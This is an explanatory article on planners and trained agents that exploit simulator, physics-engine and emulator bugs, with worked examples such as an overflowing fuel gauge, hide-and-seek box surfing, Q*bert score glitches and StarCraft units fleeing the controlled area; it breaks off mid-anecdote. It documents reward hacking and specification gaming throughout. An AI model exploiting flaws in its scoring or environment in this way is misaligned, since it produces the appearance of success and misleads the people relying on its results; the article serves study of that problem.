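# Planners that exploit simulator bugs instead of the intended model

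## Planners, simulators and the difference between rules and code

A planner is a computer program that chooses actions by trying out sequences of them in a model and comparing the predicted results. Examples include a chess program that looks several moves ahead and control software that samples a few hundred possible movements for a robot arm, predicts where each would end, and carries out the best. The model is often a simulator, which is code that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, usually with a score. Simulators, like other software, have bugs, and a planner can return a plan that succeeds only because of one.

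In black-box planning, the planner can run the simulator but has no readable description of what the actions do. *Efficient Black-Box Planning Using Macro-Actions with Focused Effects* (2020) defines such a problem by five parts: a set of states, each an assignment of values to some variables; a function A(s) that gives the valid actions in state s; a function Sim(s, a) that returns the next state; a start state; and a goal. The alternative is a declarative model, written in a planning language, from which a program can read what each action requires and changes. *Planning for Novelty* (2021) gives one reason to use a simulator instead: some problems are easier for non-specialists to specify as a simulation engine. But most planners then lose their heuristics, the estimates that guide the search, because they derive these from the declarative description. A declarative model also states rules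 such as "moving requires fuel" where anyone can inspect them, while in a simulator such a rule is somewhere in the code, or missing if the programmer forgot it.

Unlike a planner, a trained policy is a fixed rule that maps observations to actions, and it does no searching when it acts. Reinforcement learning produces such rules by trial and error, adjusting them towards higher reward; evolutionary methods produce them by keeping and varying the best members of a population. In both cases the search happens during training, often inside a simulator, so a bug can shape a policy much as it can shape a plan. After a programmer repairs the simulator, a planner uses the repaired code at its next decision, whereas a policy keeps the behaviour it acquired from the bug until someone retrains it. Most documented exploits come from trained policies and evolutionary search. They show what optimisation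 against a simulator tends to produce, but they apply to planners in the strict sense only by analogy.

### What a planner maximises

Two models stand behind every simulator. The specified model consists of the states, actions and rules that the designer intends, whether or not anyone has written them down. Call it T_spec(s, a): the state that ought to follow when the agent takes action a in state s. The implemented model consists of the states and transitions that the code actually produces. Call it T_code(s, a). Given a start state s_0 and a candidate plan a_1, …, a_n, the planner computes

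s_t = T_code(s_(t−1), a_t) for t = 1, …, n

and returns the plan with the highest score R(s_0, a_1, s_1, …, a_n, s_n) among those it has tried. T_spec appears nowhere in this calculation. The rules influence the plan only as far as the programmer got them into the code, and two simulators with different rulebooks but identical code yield identical plans. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes mostly about trained policies, make the same observation about learning agents: human players respect many unstated constraints out of common sense, and an agent is subject only to those in the implementation.

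In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave a large language model the written rules of a board or card game, plus records of some randomly played games, and had it write a Python program with functions for the legal moves, the next state and the reward. The rules text corresponds to T_spec and the program to T_code. In games without hidden information, Monte Carlo tree search then chose moves by running the program to simulate games, spending more of them on moves that had done well so far. The system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that picked its moves directly, in nine of ten games. Lehrach and colleagues say that more computing time brings play closer to optimal, provided that everything the language model wrote is correct.

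A small experiment in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) suggests how much that condition matters. A planner that looked three steps ahead scored 7.5 whether it used a verified program or the true environment. A simple reactive rule with no lookahead scored 5.0. A planner that looked two steps ahead using a language model's predictions of the next states scored 0.0, although an unknown share of that failure may come from replies that the software could not parse.

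*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) proves a bound on how much faulty code can change a planner's results in a game. The bound applies to a planner whose choices depend only on its model's responses and a random seed. If the planner uses the correct game as its model in one run and faulty code in another, against the same opponent and with the same seeds, the runs are identical until the search first queries a state and action on which the two models differ. The expected results, with a win counting 1 and a loss 0, can therefore differ by at most the probability that such a query occurs during a game. A planner queries many moves that it never plays, so a bug on a branch that it only considers can still change what it does.

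### A robot with an empty tank

Consider a delivery robot on a road of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6. A state is a pair (x, f), where x is the robot's cell and f the fuel in its tank. The robot starts at (2, 2). The customer is at cell 6 and the only pump is at cell 0. There are three actions. *Left* and *right* move the robot one cell and burn one unit of fuel; *fill*, which works only at the pump, sets the tank to 10. Every action costs one point, and reaching the customer earns 20 points and ends the run. The robot may move only if it has fuel, so the designer's rule for moving right, anywhere short of cell 6, is

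T_spec((x, f), right) = (x + 1, f − 1) if f ≥ 1, and (x, f) otherwise.

The programmer forgets the condition. The programmer also stores fuel as an unsigned 8-bit number, a format that has room only for the whole numbers from 0 to 255. Arithmetic in this format wraps round. As the C manual from GNU, a free-software project, explains, unsigned arithmetic ignores overflow and produces the true result modulo 2^n, where n is the number of bits. With eight bits, 0 minus 1 becomes 255. What the code computes is therefore

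T_code((x, f), right) = (x + 1, (f − 1) mod 256).

The customer is four cells away and the tank covers only two, so the designer expects a detour: left, left, fill, and then right six times. The robot arrives after nine actions with four units left and a score of 20 − 9 = 11, the highest possible under the rules. But a planner that uses the code as its model and tries all 29,523 sequences of one to nine actions returns "right, right, right, right".

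| Action | State under T_spec | State under T_code |
|---|---|---|
| start | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| right | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| right | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| right | (4, 0) | (5, 255) |
| right | (4, 0) | (6, 254) |
| Final score | −4 | 16 |

Under the rules the robot never gets past cell 4, but in the code it leaves cell 4 with an empty tank, arrives at cell 5 with 255 units and delivers the parcel for 16 points. The search has worked correctly, since 16 is the maximum of the function it maximises.

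Any behaviour of the implemented model that the specified model does not contain is an implementation artifact, and a plan whose score depends on one is an exploit. The robot's simulator has two artifacts, the missing check and the wraparound. The missing check is enough to allow the exploit. If fuel were stored as an ordinary signed number, the tank would read −1 and then −2, and the robot would still arrive for 16 points. The wraparound hides the error, because 254 looks like a healthy fuel reading and a test for negative fuel would never detect it. It can also increase the exploit's score. If the designer had awarded a point for each unit of fuel left on arrival, the detour would score 15 and the exploit 270.

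Confinement means that a planner's plans rely on nothing outside its model. Whether the robot's planner meets that standard depends on whether "its model" means T_code or T_spec, which is disputed.

### Why search finds rare bugs

The fuel bug is easy to hit, since three moves to the right set it off. Suppose instead that only one plan in a million touches a bug, and that a planner draws ten million plans independently. Each draw misses the bug with probability 1 − 10^-6, so the chance that at least one draw meets it is

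1 − (1 − 10^-6)^(10^7) ≈ 0.99995.

On average, ten of the ten million plans trigger the bug. A tester who tries a thousand plans drawn the same way has about a one in a thousand chance of seeing it.

The planner then scores the candidates and returns the one with the highest score. Of the ten plans that trigger the bug, it discards those the bug harms, along with millions of mediocre candidates. If the bug lifts any of the others above the best plan that doesn't trigger it, the planner returns a plan that exploits the bug. The returned plan is therefore very unrepresentative of the candidates, and a bug that affects one in a million of them can affect the returned plan almost every time.

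Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this kind of selection in real planners that replace hand-written simulators with neural networks trained to predict the future. One planner used the cross-entropy method, which samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and samples the next batch around those. On 148 navigation problems with a door between two rooms, they executed the planner's current plan after every round. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. Their explanation is that some plans have a low predicted cost because they are good and others only because the model's prediction is wrong, and that a longer search can keep more of the second kind. The size of the effect varied across thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven,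 the final plans failed 14% to 68% of the problems an earlier round had solved, and in the other six they failed at most 8%.

The figure of 0.99995 is only an illustration, because real planners do not draw their plans independently. In the cross-entropy method, once one of the 30 surviving plans exploits a bug that raises its score, later batches can shift towards similar plans, so the search reaches the bug much more often than blind sampling would. But guidance can also steer the search away from the part of the model that contains the bug, and then even an enormous number of draws may never reach it.

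Aguilar Martín gives an example of the first kind. He added a rule to a small chess-like game: if both generals are alive when play reaches the limit of 100 moves, the side with more pieces wins. This rule decided 2.5% of randomly played games but roughly half of the games between competent planners. The code was checked on 40 random games, and the probability that a sample of that size never triggers such a rule is (1 − 0.0253)^40, or about 36%. A planner whose code lacked the rule took 40.4% of the points against an opponent with the complete game, while two planners with the complete game split the points almost evenly. The defect made the planner misjudge positions and earned it no undeserved score, but the search reached the defect in the same way as when a planner exploits a bug.

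### Three faults that look alike

When a plan scores well in simulation but turns out badly in use, the fault may be in the code, the objective or the rules. A fault in any of the three can cause the robot to run dry.

A wrong objective rewards something other than what the designer wants. Suppose the score rewarded closeness to the customer after four actions. The best plan would then take the robot to cell 4 and leave it there without fuel, even in a simulator that followed every rule. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a learning agent that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) reports the same problem in a planner that samples action sequences and uses a scoring function learned from preference labels.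 On one robot drawer task, searching harder raised the learned score of the robot's behavior while the true return fell. The scoring function had 88% accuracy in an ordinary check on held-out data, yet its ranking of the planner's own proposals correlated at only 0.07 with the true reward.

A specified model can also be wrong about the world. If the real motor burns two units per cell but the rules say one, the designer's detour leaves the robot stranded at cell 1, one cell short of the pump, even though the code implements the rules correctly. The failures that Tian and colleagues measured are of this kind or close to it. Their networks ran as programmed but predicted the wrong future, in one task partly because position labels in the training data disagreed with the images.

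The remaining fault is code that departs from the specified model, as with the missing fuel check. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes another case, an evolved aircraft-braking controller from 1997 that earned a perfect score because an overflowing force rolled over to zero. Planners that exploit simulator bugs belong only in this category. This fault has a practical advantage over the other two, because someone can find it by comparing T_code with T_spec, without measuring the world or inquiring further into what the designer values. In the other two versions of the robot's failure, the functions agree perfectly, so the comparison would find nothing.

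Researchers do not always make these distinctions. Lehman and colleagues separate "misspecified fitness functions" from "unintended debugging", in which evolution exploits bugs. Krakovna and colleagues count exploiting simulator bugs as specification gaming, their term for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. They argue that the bug itself matters less than the designer's false assumption about the simulator. That is a fair description of how such failures arise, but the distinctions still help whoever has to repair one, because writing a new reward function, correcting a rulebook and patching software are different jobs.

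The boundary can still blur. Dharna and colleagues call it "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the environment's constraints jointly define a task. The robot's designer could stop the exploit without removing the artifact by subtracting 300 points from any plan that moves on an empty tank. Aguilar Martín's missing rule raises a different problem. He had a language model write the game program from a rules text that omitted the piece-count rule, so the program could match that text exactly and still differ from the game he had in mind. Such code is correct according to the text, and it counts as a departure only because the specified model is what the designer intends, including anything the designer failed to write down.

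## How agents have exploited physics engines

A physics engine simulates moving bodies. Its specified model is usually ordinary mechanics, in which bodies accelerate in proportion to the forces on them, solid things do not pass through each other, and energy does not appear from nowhere. A computer cannot follow motion continuously, so the engine advances time in steps, often of a hundredth of a second or less. In each step it adds up the forces on every body, calculates the accelerations, updates velocities and positions, and pushes apart any bodies that overlap. It stores the results as numbers of limited size and precision.

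Each of these operations departs slightly from the laws of mechanics, even when the programmer has made no mistake. The errors are too small to matter for most motions, but an optimiser maximising speed or height will favour the motions for which they are large and helpful. Only one of the cases that follow, a simulated cheetah from 2021, was controlled by a planner.

### Time steps that create energy

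Take a body on a spring that accelerates it by −ω²x, where x is its distance from the rest position and ω sets how fast it oscillates. The simplest way to advance the body is the explicit Euler method, which uses the position and velocity at the start of a step for the whole of that step:

x_(n+1) = x_n + h·v_n

v_(n+1) = v_n − h·ω²·x_n

The energy per unit of mass is E_n = ½(v_n² + ω²x_n²). A real frictionless spring keeps this constant, trading speed for stretch and back again. Putting the Euler step into the formula gives

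E_(n+1) = ½[(v_n − hω²x_n)² + ω²(x_n + hv_n)²]

= ½[v_n² + ω²x_n² + h²ω²(v_n² + ω²x_n²)]

= (1 + (hω)²)·E_n.

The two cross terms, −2hω²x_n·v_n and +2hω²x_n·v_n, cancel. What remains is always positive, so every step adds energy wherever the body happens to be.

The first step shows where the extra energy comes from. Suppose the spring is stretched to x = 1 and released from rest, with ω = 10 and h = 0.01. Because the starting velocity is zero, Euler's method leaves the body at x = 1 but gives it a velocity of −1. The body is now moving while the spring is still fully stretched, so the energy has risen from 50 to 50.5 when it should have stayed constant. The energy grows by the same factor, 1.01, at every step. After 1,000 steps, or ten simulated seconds, it is about 21,000 times its starting value and the body swings about 145 times as far.

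| ω | h | Steps in 10 seconds | Energy multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 21,000 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10^17 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 2,000 | 147 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 2.7 |

Over a fixed time T, the factor is roughly e^(T·h·ω²) as long as hω is small. Doubling the oscillation rate ω quadruples the exponent, while halving the time step h only halves it. A programmer who tests the engine on slow movements will therefore see almost nothing wrong, but an agent can exploit the error by moving fast.

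In the early 1990s, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures, some of which exploited errors in his physics simulator. The creatures' bodies consisted of connected blocks, small neural networks set the torques at the joints, and evolution varied both together. Lehman and colleagues report that the simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion. When Sims selected creatures for swimming, some evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the method's accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

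The factor of 21,000 does not carry over to Sims's creatures, which are not springs and lose energy to water resistance that a frictionless spring would keep. But the dependence on ω fits what Sims saw. A small, light part can oscillate faster than a heavy one under the same force, and evolution could change the size of the parts as well as how they moved. This could happen without a coding error, because the approximation Sims chose contained an energy source that his intended physics did not.

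One fix for the spring is to compute the new velocity first and use it to move the body. This keeps v² + ω²x² − hω²xv exactly constant. With ω = 10 and h = 0.01, the energy varies by about 5% either way but never drifts. Sims's finished simulator used a more accurate Runge-Kutta method that shortens the step when its estimated error grows. The table also suggests testing a finished plan by replaying it with a smaller step to see whether its advantage shrinks.

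### Contacts that push too hard

A physics engine that checks for contacts once per time step can detect a collision late. With a time step of 0.01 seconds, a body falling at 1 metre per second may sink as much as a centimetre into the floor before the engine detects the overlap. Many engines then apply a force that grows with the depth of the overlap, as if the floor were a stiff spring.

Suppose the body weighs 1 kilogram and the floor's stiffness is 10,000 newtons per metre. At a depth of one centimetre, the floor's spring stores ½ × 10,000 × 0.01² = 0.5 joules. The body did no work to compress the spring, so it also keeps all 0.5 joules of its kinetic energy. Even if the engine computes the rest of the bounce perfectly, the body leaves with 1 joule, twice its original energy. Doubling the time step to 0.02 seconds allows an overlap of two centimetres, which stores 2 joules, and the body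 leaves with five times its original energy.

Lehman and colleagues describe soft robots, evolved by Cheney and others, that profited from this kind of error. The simulator set its time step by a rule of thumb that treated robots with more cells as less stable and gave them shorter steps. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, so their steps were long. Their lowest cells then sank into the ground between steps, the engine pushed them out again, and the energy this added made the robots vibrate and drift swiftly across the floor. The search had found motions that exploited a flaw, and had also changed the robots' bodies in a way that made the simulator less accurate. The researchers responded by raising the minimum size, increasing the damping at the ground and adjusting the step rule.

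When Sims selected his creatures for jumping, they exploited a bug in the collision code. If two corners of a creature's own body touched in a certain way, the code produced an error that threw the creature into the air. After he patched such exploits, evolution produced many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. His page about the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, has a video of "bloopers" that includes some of the cheating.

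### Ramps through walls and rides on boxes

The best-known physics exploits come from a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues had two teams compete in MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics research. The agents were policies trained with reinforcement learning over hundreds of millions of games.

Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps and a random layout of fixed walls and rooms. An agent was a sphere that could apply a horizontal force to itself, turn, grab the nearest object in front of it, and lock an object so that only its team could release it. A game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 40% of them. After that, the hiders scored 1 for each step in which they were all out of sight and −1 for each step in which a seeker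 saw any of them, and the seekers scored the opposite. An agent that strayed too far outside an 18-metre square scored −10, and no part of the reward depended directly on the boxes or ramps.

The researchers added the penalty for straying, along with walls around the arena, to stop an earlier exploit. According to Dharna and colleagues, the arena had no edge in the first builds, and the hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards forever, using it as a screen. This strategy always won. Packt Hub, a technology site that summarised OpenAI's own list of surprising behaviours, gives a milder version in which the hiders carried a box and ran away only in rare cases. The designers had assumed a boundary but had not coded one, so the hiders could run away without breaking any law of physics.

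Some hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the arena at an angle that sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The designers intended the walls to be solid and coded them that way, but the engine computed the wrong contact response to a hard push. MuJoCo lets bodies overlap slightly and pushes back with a limited force, which is presumably how enough pressure in an awkward corner could drive one object past another. Packt Hub reports that seekers could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

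Box surfing, the exploit that made the project famous, came very late in training. The hiders began building shelters from boxes after about 25 million games. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the final stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, and ride it to the hiders' shelter. At 240 steps a game, that is about 91 billion steps.

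Box surfing worked because an agent's movement action applied a force to the agent whether or not it was touching the ground. A person who stands on a box and pulls at it goes nowhere, because the forces between person and box cancel. Something outside the pair, such as the ground, has to push on them. In the game, the movement force acted without any such outside push, so an agent standing on a box and gripping it could move forward and take the box with it.

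MuJoCo simulated box surfing correctly, given the force it received. The error was in the environment, which didn't check that the agent was standing on the ground before applying that force. This omission resembles the missing fuel check in the delivery robot's simulator. The two exploits therefore need different repairs. Better contact code would keep the ramps inside the arena but wouldn't stop box surfing, which needs a ground check.

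The hiders learned to counter surfing by locking every box before building their shelter. This defence was only partly effective, and their reward kept falling even after they had discovered it. Baker and colleagues think that teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything. Teams of two and three locked 25% and 36% more boxes, respectively, than a lone hider.

"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" lists box surfing as one of six stages of emergent strategy, though other researchers might have treated it as a bug to fix. The OpenAI team was surprised by the surfing, which suggests that they had not intended the physics to allow it. OpenAI's own account of the project notes that agents quite often exploit an environment or physics engine in unintended ways.

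Patching one exploit does not always prevent another. Lehman and colleagues describe how William Punch worked with physicists on an evolutionary search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a well-vetted model of interatomic forces that the physicists supplied. The search returned an arrangement with every atom at the same point in space, which the model had never excluded. After the physicists excluded it, the next run produced excellent energies but violated a different physical law, and they gave up the collaboration. Sims's patches worked better, and neither case shows how often patches fail. Still, a designer who has added one missing constraint has little reason to assume that no others are missing.

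### Numbers too large to store

Most engines store positions, velocities and forces as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, about seven for a 32-bit number. A body 100 kilometres from the origin with a velocity of 1 metre per second should advance by a millimetre in each time step of a thousandth of a second. But neighbouring 32-bit numbers at that distance are almost 8 millimetres apart, so the sum rounds back to the old position and the body never moves.

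A floating-point result that is too large for its format becomes a special value for infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN ("not a number"), which spreads into almost every later calculation that uses it. Whole numbers that grow too large often wrap round instead, as the robot's fuel gauge did.

An overflow directly raised a score in Robert Feldt's 1997 work, which Lehman and colleagues include in their collection. Feldt was evolving software to control the gear that stops aircraft on the deck of a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums to stop the aircraft quickly but smoothly. The score rewarded low mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot.

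Feldt expected a long search, but evolution almost immediately produced controllers that seemed nearly perfect at stopping aircraft, even heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the physics simulation. When the hook caught the cable, an enormous braking force overflowed the calculation, and the stored value sometimes rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress, so the most violent controllers scored best. Feldt might have caught this by comparing the recorded force with the change in speed, because an aircraft cannot stop without a force slowing it.

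Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, worked with PETS, a system that trains a group of neural networks to predict what will happen next, then plans with their predictions using the cross-entropy method. One task was HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged body in the MuJoCo simulator whose reward is its forward speed. The simulator overflowed on this task, although the planner searched only the networks' predictions and never the simulator itself.

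PETS therefore worked with two models. It tried out its plans in the learned networks and carried out the chosen actions in MuJoCo, which returned the real score and the data for the next round of training. In planning terms, the networks were the implemented model that PETS searched, and MuJoCo served as the outside world.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether automatic tuning could improve on a human expert's settings, including the networks' learning rate and the number of action sequences the planner sampled. Each agent had 300 trials of 1,000 steps. One tuning method, population-based training, ran many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best, then varied the copies' settings. The tuned agents reached about ten times the final return of agents with the expert's settings on HalfCheetah, but only 1.5 to 2 times on Hopper, a one-legged body. In the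 most successful HalfCheetah search, the best five agents averaged around 50,000 points.

These agents were turning cartwheels instead of running. In *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, an article about the same experiment, Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain that a stumble could turn into a cartwheel, and that repeated cartwheels built up far more speed than running could. Eventually the MuJoCo simulation became unstable. At a simulated time of 40.42 seconds, MuJoCo logged a warning along the lines of "Nan, Inf or huge value in QACC at DOF 0. The simulation is unstable". QACC is MuJoCo's list of accelerations, and DOF 0 is the first of the directions in which the body can move. So many agents broke the simulation that Zhang and colleagues cut off a method's training curve once a third of its agents had stopped with this error.

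PETS never tested candidate plans in MuJoCo, so it must have picked up the simulator's behaviour in other ways. One was through its training data. Once a few stumbles had turned into fast rolls, the networks could learn to predict such rolls and the planner could choose them. The other was through tuning, in which an outer search scored agents by their actual returns in MuJoCo and copied the best agents' networks, settings and data. When the researchers stopped the search from copying the data, performance fell by 75% in runs that tuned the networks' training settings. A variant that sent failing agents back to earlier checkpoints produced good runners but no cartwheels, because an agent had to fall over before it could learn to roll.

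How far this counts as exploiting a bug is debatable. Zhang and colleagues say that their algorithm discovered a bug that lets the forward speed rise towards infinity. But the overflow added no reward, since the points came from the speed before it, and the crash stopped the run. The cartwheel is not obviously illegal either, because the reward was for speed and the task did not forbid rolling. That part looks more like a badly chosen objective. Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers, mentions in Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* that the case joined DeepMind's list of specification gaming, a category broad enough to include both simulator bugs and badly chosen objectives. HalfCheetah is good evidence that a planner can push an engine outside the range in which its results are meaningful, but Feldt's controllers are the better example of an overflow that improves the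 score.

### What carries over to newer engines

The clearest of these exploits date from the early 1990s to 2021, so they cannot show how often agents exploit 2026 physics engines. The 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues still uses the 2019 hide-and-seek agents as its main example of physics bugs.

Dharna and colleagues group a later MuJoCo-style case, from Batra and others in 2024, with exploits of bugs in hand-written engines. In this case, a reinforcement learning method searched for many different ways for a simulated humanoid to move. The usual version of the task ends an attempt when the robot's torso drops too low. With this rule removed, the robot fell over at once and learned to propel itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost never touching the ground. Sliding on the hips doesn't require an error in the physics, and the designers had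 removed the rule on purpose, so the case is weak evidence of whether engines have become more accurate.

The causes of the older exploits remain. Engines that run thousands of simulations at once on graphics processors still advance time in steps, resolve contacts with finite forces, and store numbers in fixed formats. Many use 32-bit numbers for speed, which makes rounding coarser than with 64-bit numbers. Better integrators and smaller steps can shrink the errors, but the remaining error varies with the engine's version and settings, so users have to measure it in the configuration they run, for instance with automated tests of the engine.

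Faster engines also let an optimiser explore more in the same time. Baker and colleagues' agents took 34 hours and 31.7 billion steps to reach the stage of locking away the ramps, and about 91 billion steps to reach surfing. An engine running four million steps a second would complete 91 billion in a little over six hours.

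## How agents have exploited games and emulators

An agent that plays an old video game on a modern computer usually depends on four layers: the game's original rules, a version written for a particular console, an emulator that imitates the console, and a wrapper that connects the agent to the emulator. A fault in any of the last three can raise the agent's score.

In the arcade game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while enemies such as Coily, a purple snake, give chase. Pixelated Arcade, a site about old games, credits Warren Davis with designing and programming the arcade game, and Dave Hampton with the version for the Atari 2600, a home console. Such a version, called a port, has its own code and therefore its own bugs, even if the rules are supposed to be the same.

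An emulator imitates the console's processor and memory step by step, so that the code on the cartridge can run on another machine. The wrapper turns the agent's actions into joystick positions, passes it pictures of the screen, reports the score and decides when a game is over. Let P be the cartridge's code, m the contents of the console's memory and j the joystick position. The emulator computes the memory one frame later as E(P, m, j). If the wrapper translates action a into joystick position W(a) and holds it for four frames, then

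m_(k+1) = E(P, m_k, W(a)) for k = 0, 1, 2, 3

and a single step of T_code leads from m_0 to m_4. The port supplies P, the emulator E and the wrapper W.

Someone can check whether the port or the emulator is at fault by entering the same inputs on a real console. If the glitch appears there too, the bug is in the port, and a faithful emulator should reproduce it. NESdev's *Game Bugs* lists games that look wrong on original Nintendo hardware, so that emulator developers do not search their own code for the cause. The same glitch can thus violate the game's specification but satisfy the emulator's, which is to behave like the console. Emulator developers have conformance tests for this.

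### A million points on a blinking pyramid

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play eight Atari games with an evolution strategy. The result was a trained policy that took in the last four processed frames. In each round, the method made 798 copies of the network, added random noise to the 1.7 million weights of each copy, and let each play one game. It then moved the weights towards the 50 best copies:

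θ_(t+1) = θ_t + σ·(w_1·ε_1 + … + w_50·ε_50)

Here θ stands for the weights, σ for the size of the noise, and ε_i for the noise in the copy that ranked i-th. The factors w_i shrink with rank and add up to 1. The best copy gets a factor of about 0.08 whether it scored ten thousand points or a million, so a freak score has limited influence on the next network. In a planner that returns the best plan it has tried, a freak score can determine the whole result.

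Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran the training three times for each game, using 400 processors for ten hours each time. In Q\*bert, one network completed the first level and then kept jumping from cube to cube, apparently at random. The cubes started to blink, the game did not advance to the second level, and the score rose to nearly a million before the wrapper ended the game at its limit of 25,000 decisions. Lehman and colleagues put the previous record at around 24,000. They add that the game's counter cannot go above 99,999 and rolled over many times, so the million must be a running total kept outside the game.

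The network could not do this reliably. It got a low score in 22 of 30 evaluation games, although its weights were the same in every game. Each game began with up to 30 random idle actions, and these small timing differences were apparently enough to make the trick fail. The best of the three training runs averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050. Eight games at about 970,000 points and 22 at a few thousand would give roughly that average. The other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

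Another Q\*bert network waited for Coily to come close and jumped off the pyramid, and Coily jumped after it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that this cost a life but earned enough points for an extra one, so the network could keep repeating it. By that account, the agent was farming points within the rules, and only the objective was at fault. In a later collection whose many co-authors include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, Lehman and colleagues describe the move as exploiting a known bug in which the game fails to deduct the life. Atari Compendium's *Q\*BERT*, a hobbyist list of the port's quirks, supports the later account. It describes the same escape on the right-hand side of the pyramid, credits it to a player, and lists the network's leap to the left as a variant.

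### Port or emulator?

In BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*, Davis said of the blinking pyramid, "This certainly doesn't look right," and he did not expect the arcade version to behave the same way. He also said he wasn't familiar with the ported code. His comment suggests that the behaviour departs from the original rules, but it doesn't show whether Hampton's port or the emulator caused it.

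Some players suspected that the emulator was at fault. One of them, posting in a thread started by LS650 (2018) on AtariAge, a forum for Atari enthusiasts, thought faulty emulation was more likely than a bug nobody had ever seen. A poster in a parallel thread, started by mckafka99 (2018), believed that the researchers' software used an old version of the emulator Stella.

Later evidence points to the port as the source of the glitch. About a month later, a player called gsampson35 reported in mckafka99's thread that he had produced it on his own console by copying the network's moves and then pausing for a split second when the level ended. Another player remembered seeing the same glitch years earlier and thought it came from moving the joystick while the game was still counting out the end-of-level bonus.

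According to Atari Compendium, a player who repeats the network's exact moves, on a real console or in Stella, soon meets a red Coily, and the next round begins normally. The glitch continues if the player pauses slightly before the first jump. It is unclear why the pause matters, but the old emulator or the wrapper's timing may have helped the network, even if the underlying bug is in the cartridge. Settling this would require recording the network's inputs frame by frame, playing them back on both machines, and comparing the machines' memory during playback.

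In 2020, a poster called ChildOfCv suggested in LS650's thread how the glitch might work. The port stores the horizontal positions of falling objects in a row of memory cells, and the next cell holds the timer for the end-of-level bonus. A separate bug sometimes makes Coily advance two squares at once. If this carried him from the second-lowest row of the pyramid to a nonexistent row below the pyramid, the code would keep writing his position into the timer. The timer would never reach zero, so the level would never end. This fits what the player remembered about the bonus count, but ChildOfCv called it "just a theory" and had not yet reproduced the glitch on a system that displays the contents of memory.

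In a clearer example, the fault was in neural networks that replaced both the game and the emulator. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), who trained one network to compress the frames of a Doom-based shooting game and another to predict what would come next. The researchers then evolved a small controller, again a trained policy, entirely inside the predicted game. In some runs, it moved in a way that kept the monsters from ever firing and made fireballs go out as they formed. The controller could also read the predicting network's internal state, which made such movements easier to find. Fireballs in the real game do not go out like this, so a policy that relied on this trick would fail there.

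### Leaving the field of control

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, a separate trained policy controls each unit of an army. In the first experiments without extra rewards for intermediate steps, the scores rose and training seemed to be going well. Then the researchers looked at the battles. Jakob Foerster, one of them, told Dharna and colleagues that the units had learned to run out of the area where the wrapper controlled them. StarCraft II's built-in computer player then took over and was good enough to win.

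StarCraft II worked as its makers intended, since it is sensible for a game to give uncontrolled units to the built-in player. The wrapper was at fault, because the researchers had assumed that their policies would control the units for the whole battle and it didn't guarantee this. They changed how the wrapper handled the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer intervene.

In the same project, policies also exploited the reward without any software bug. To make learning easier, the designers had rewarded damage to enemy units, including damage to their shields. Units of one race, the Protoss, regrow their shields over time. The policies learned to leave these units alive, wait for the shields to recover, and shoot at them again. Regrowing shields are part of the rules, so comparing T_code with T_spec would have shown no discrepancy, and fixing the problem required a different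 reward.

Commercial games also contain components that their developers did not write. Lehman and colleagues describe NERO, a 2005 game in which robots evolve while a person plays. Players place walls around the robots to train them to go round obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them climb straight up the walls. The wiggle exploited a little-known bug in Torque, the game engine that NERO's developers had used, and they had to close the loophole.

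### A crash that counts as a win

In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Most students submitted planners. According to Lehman and colleagues, one entry was an evolved neural network that took the board as input and output the coordinates of its move. Its output units used an exponential function, so it could choose squares extremely far away.

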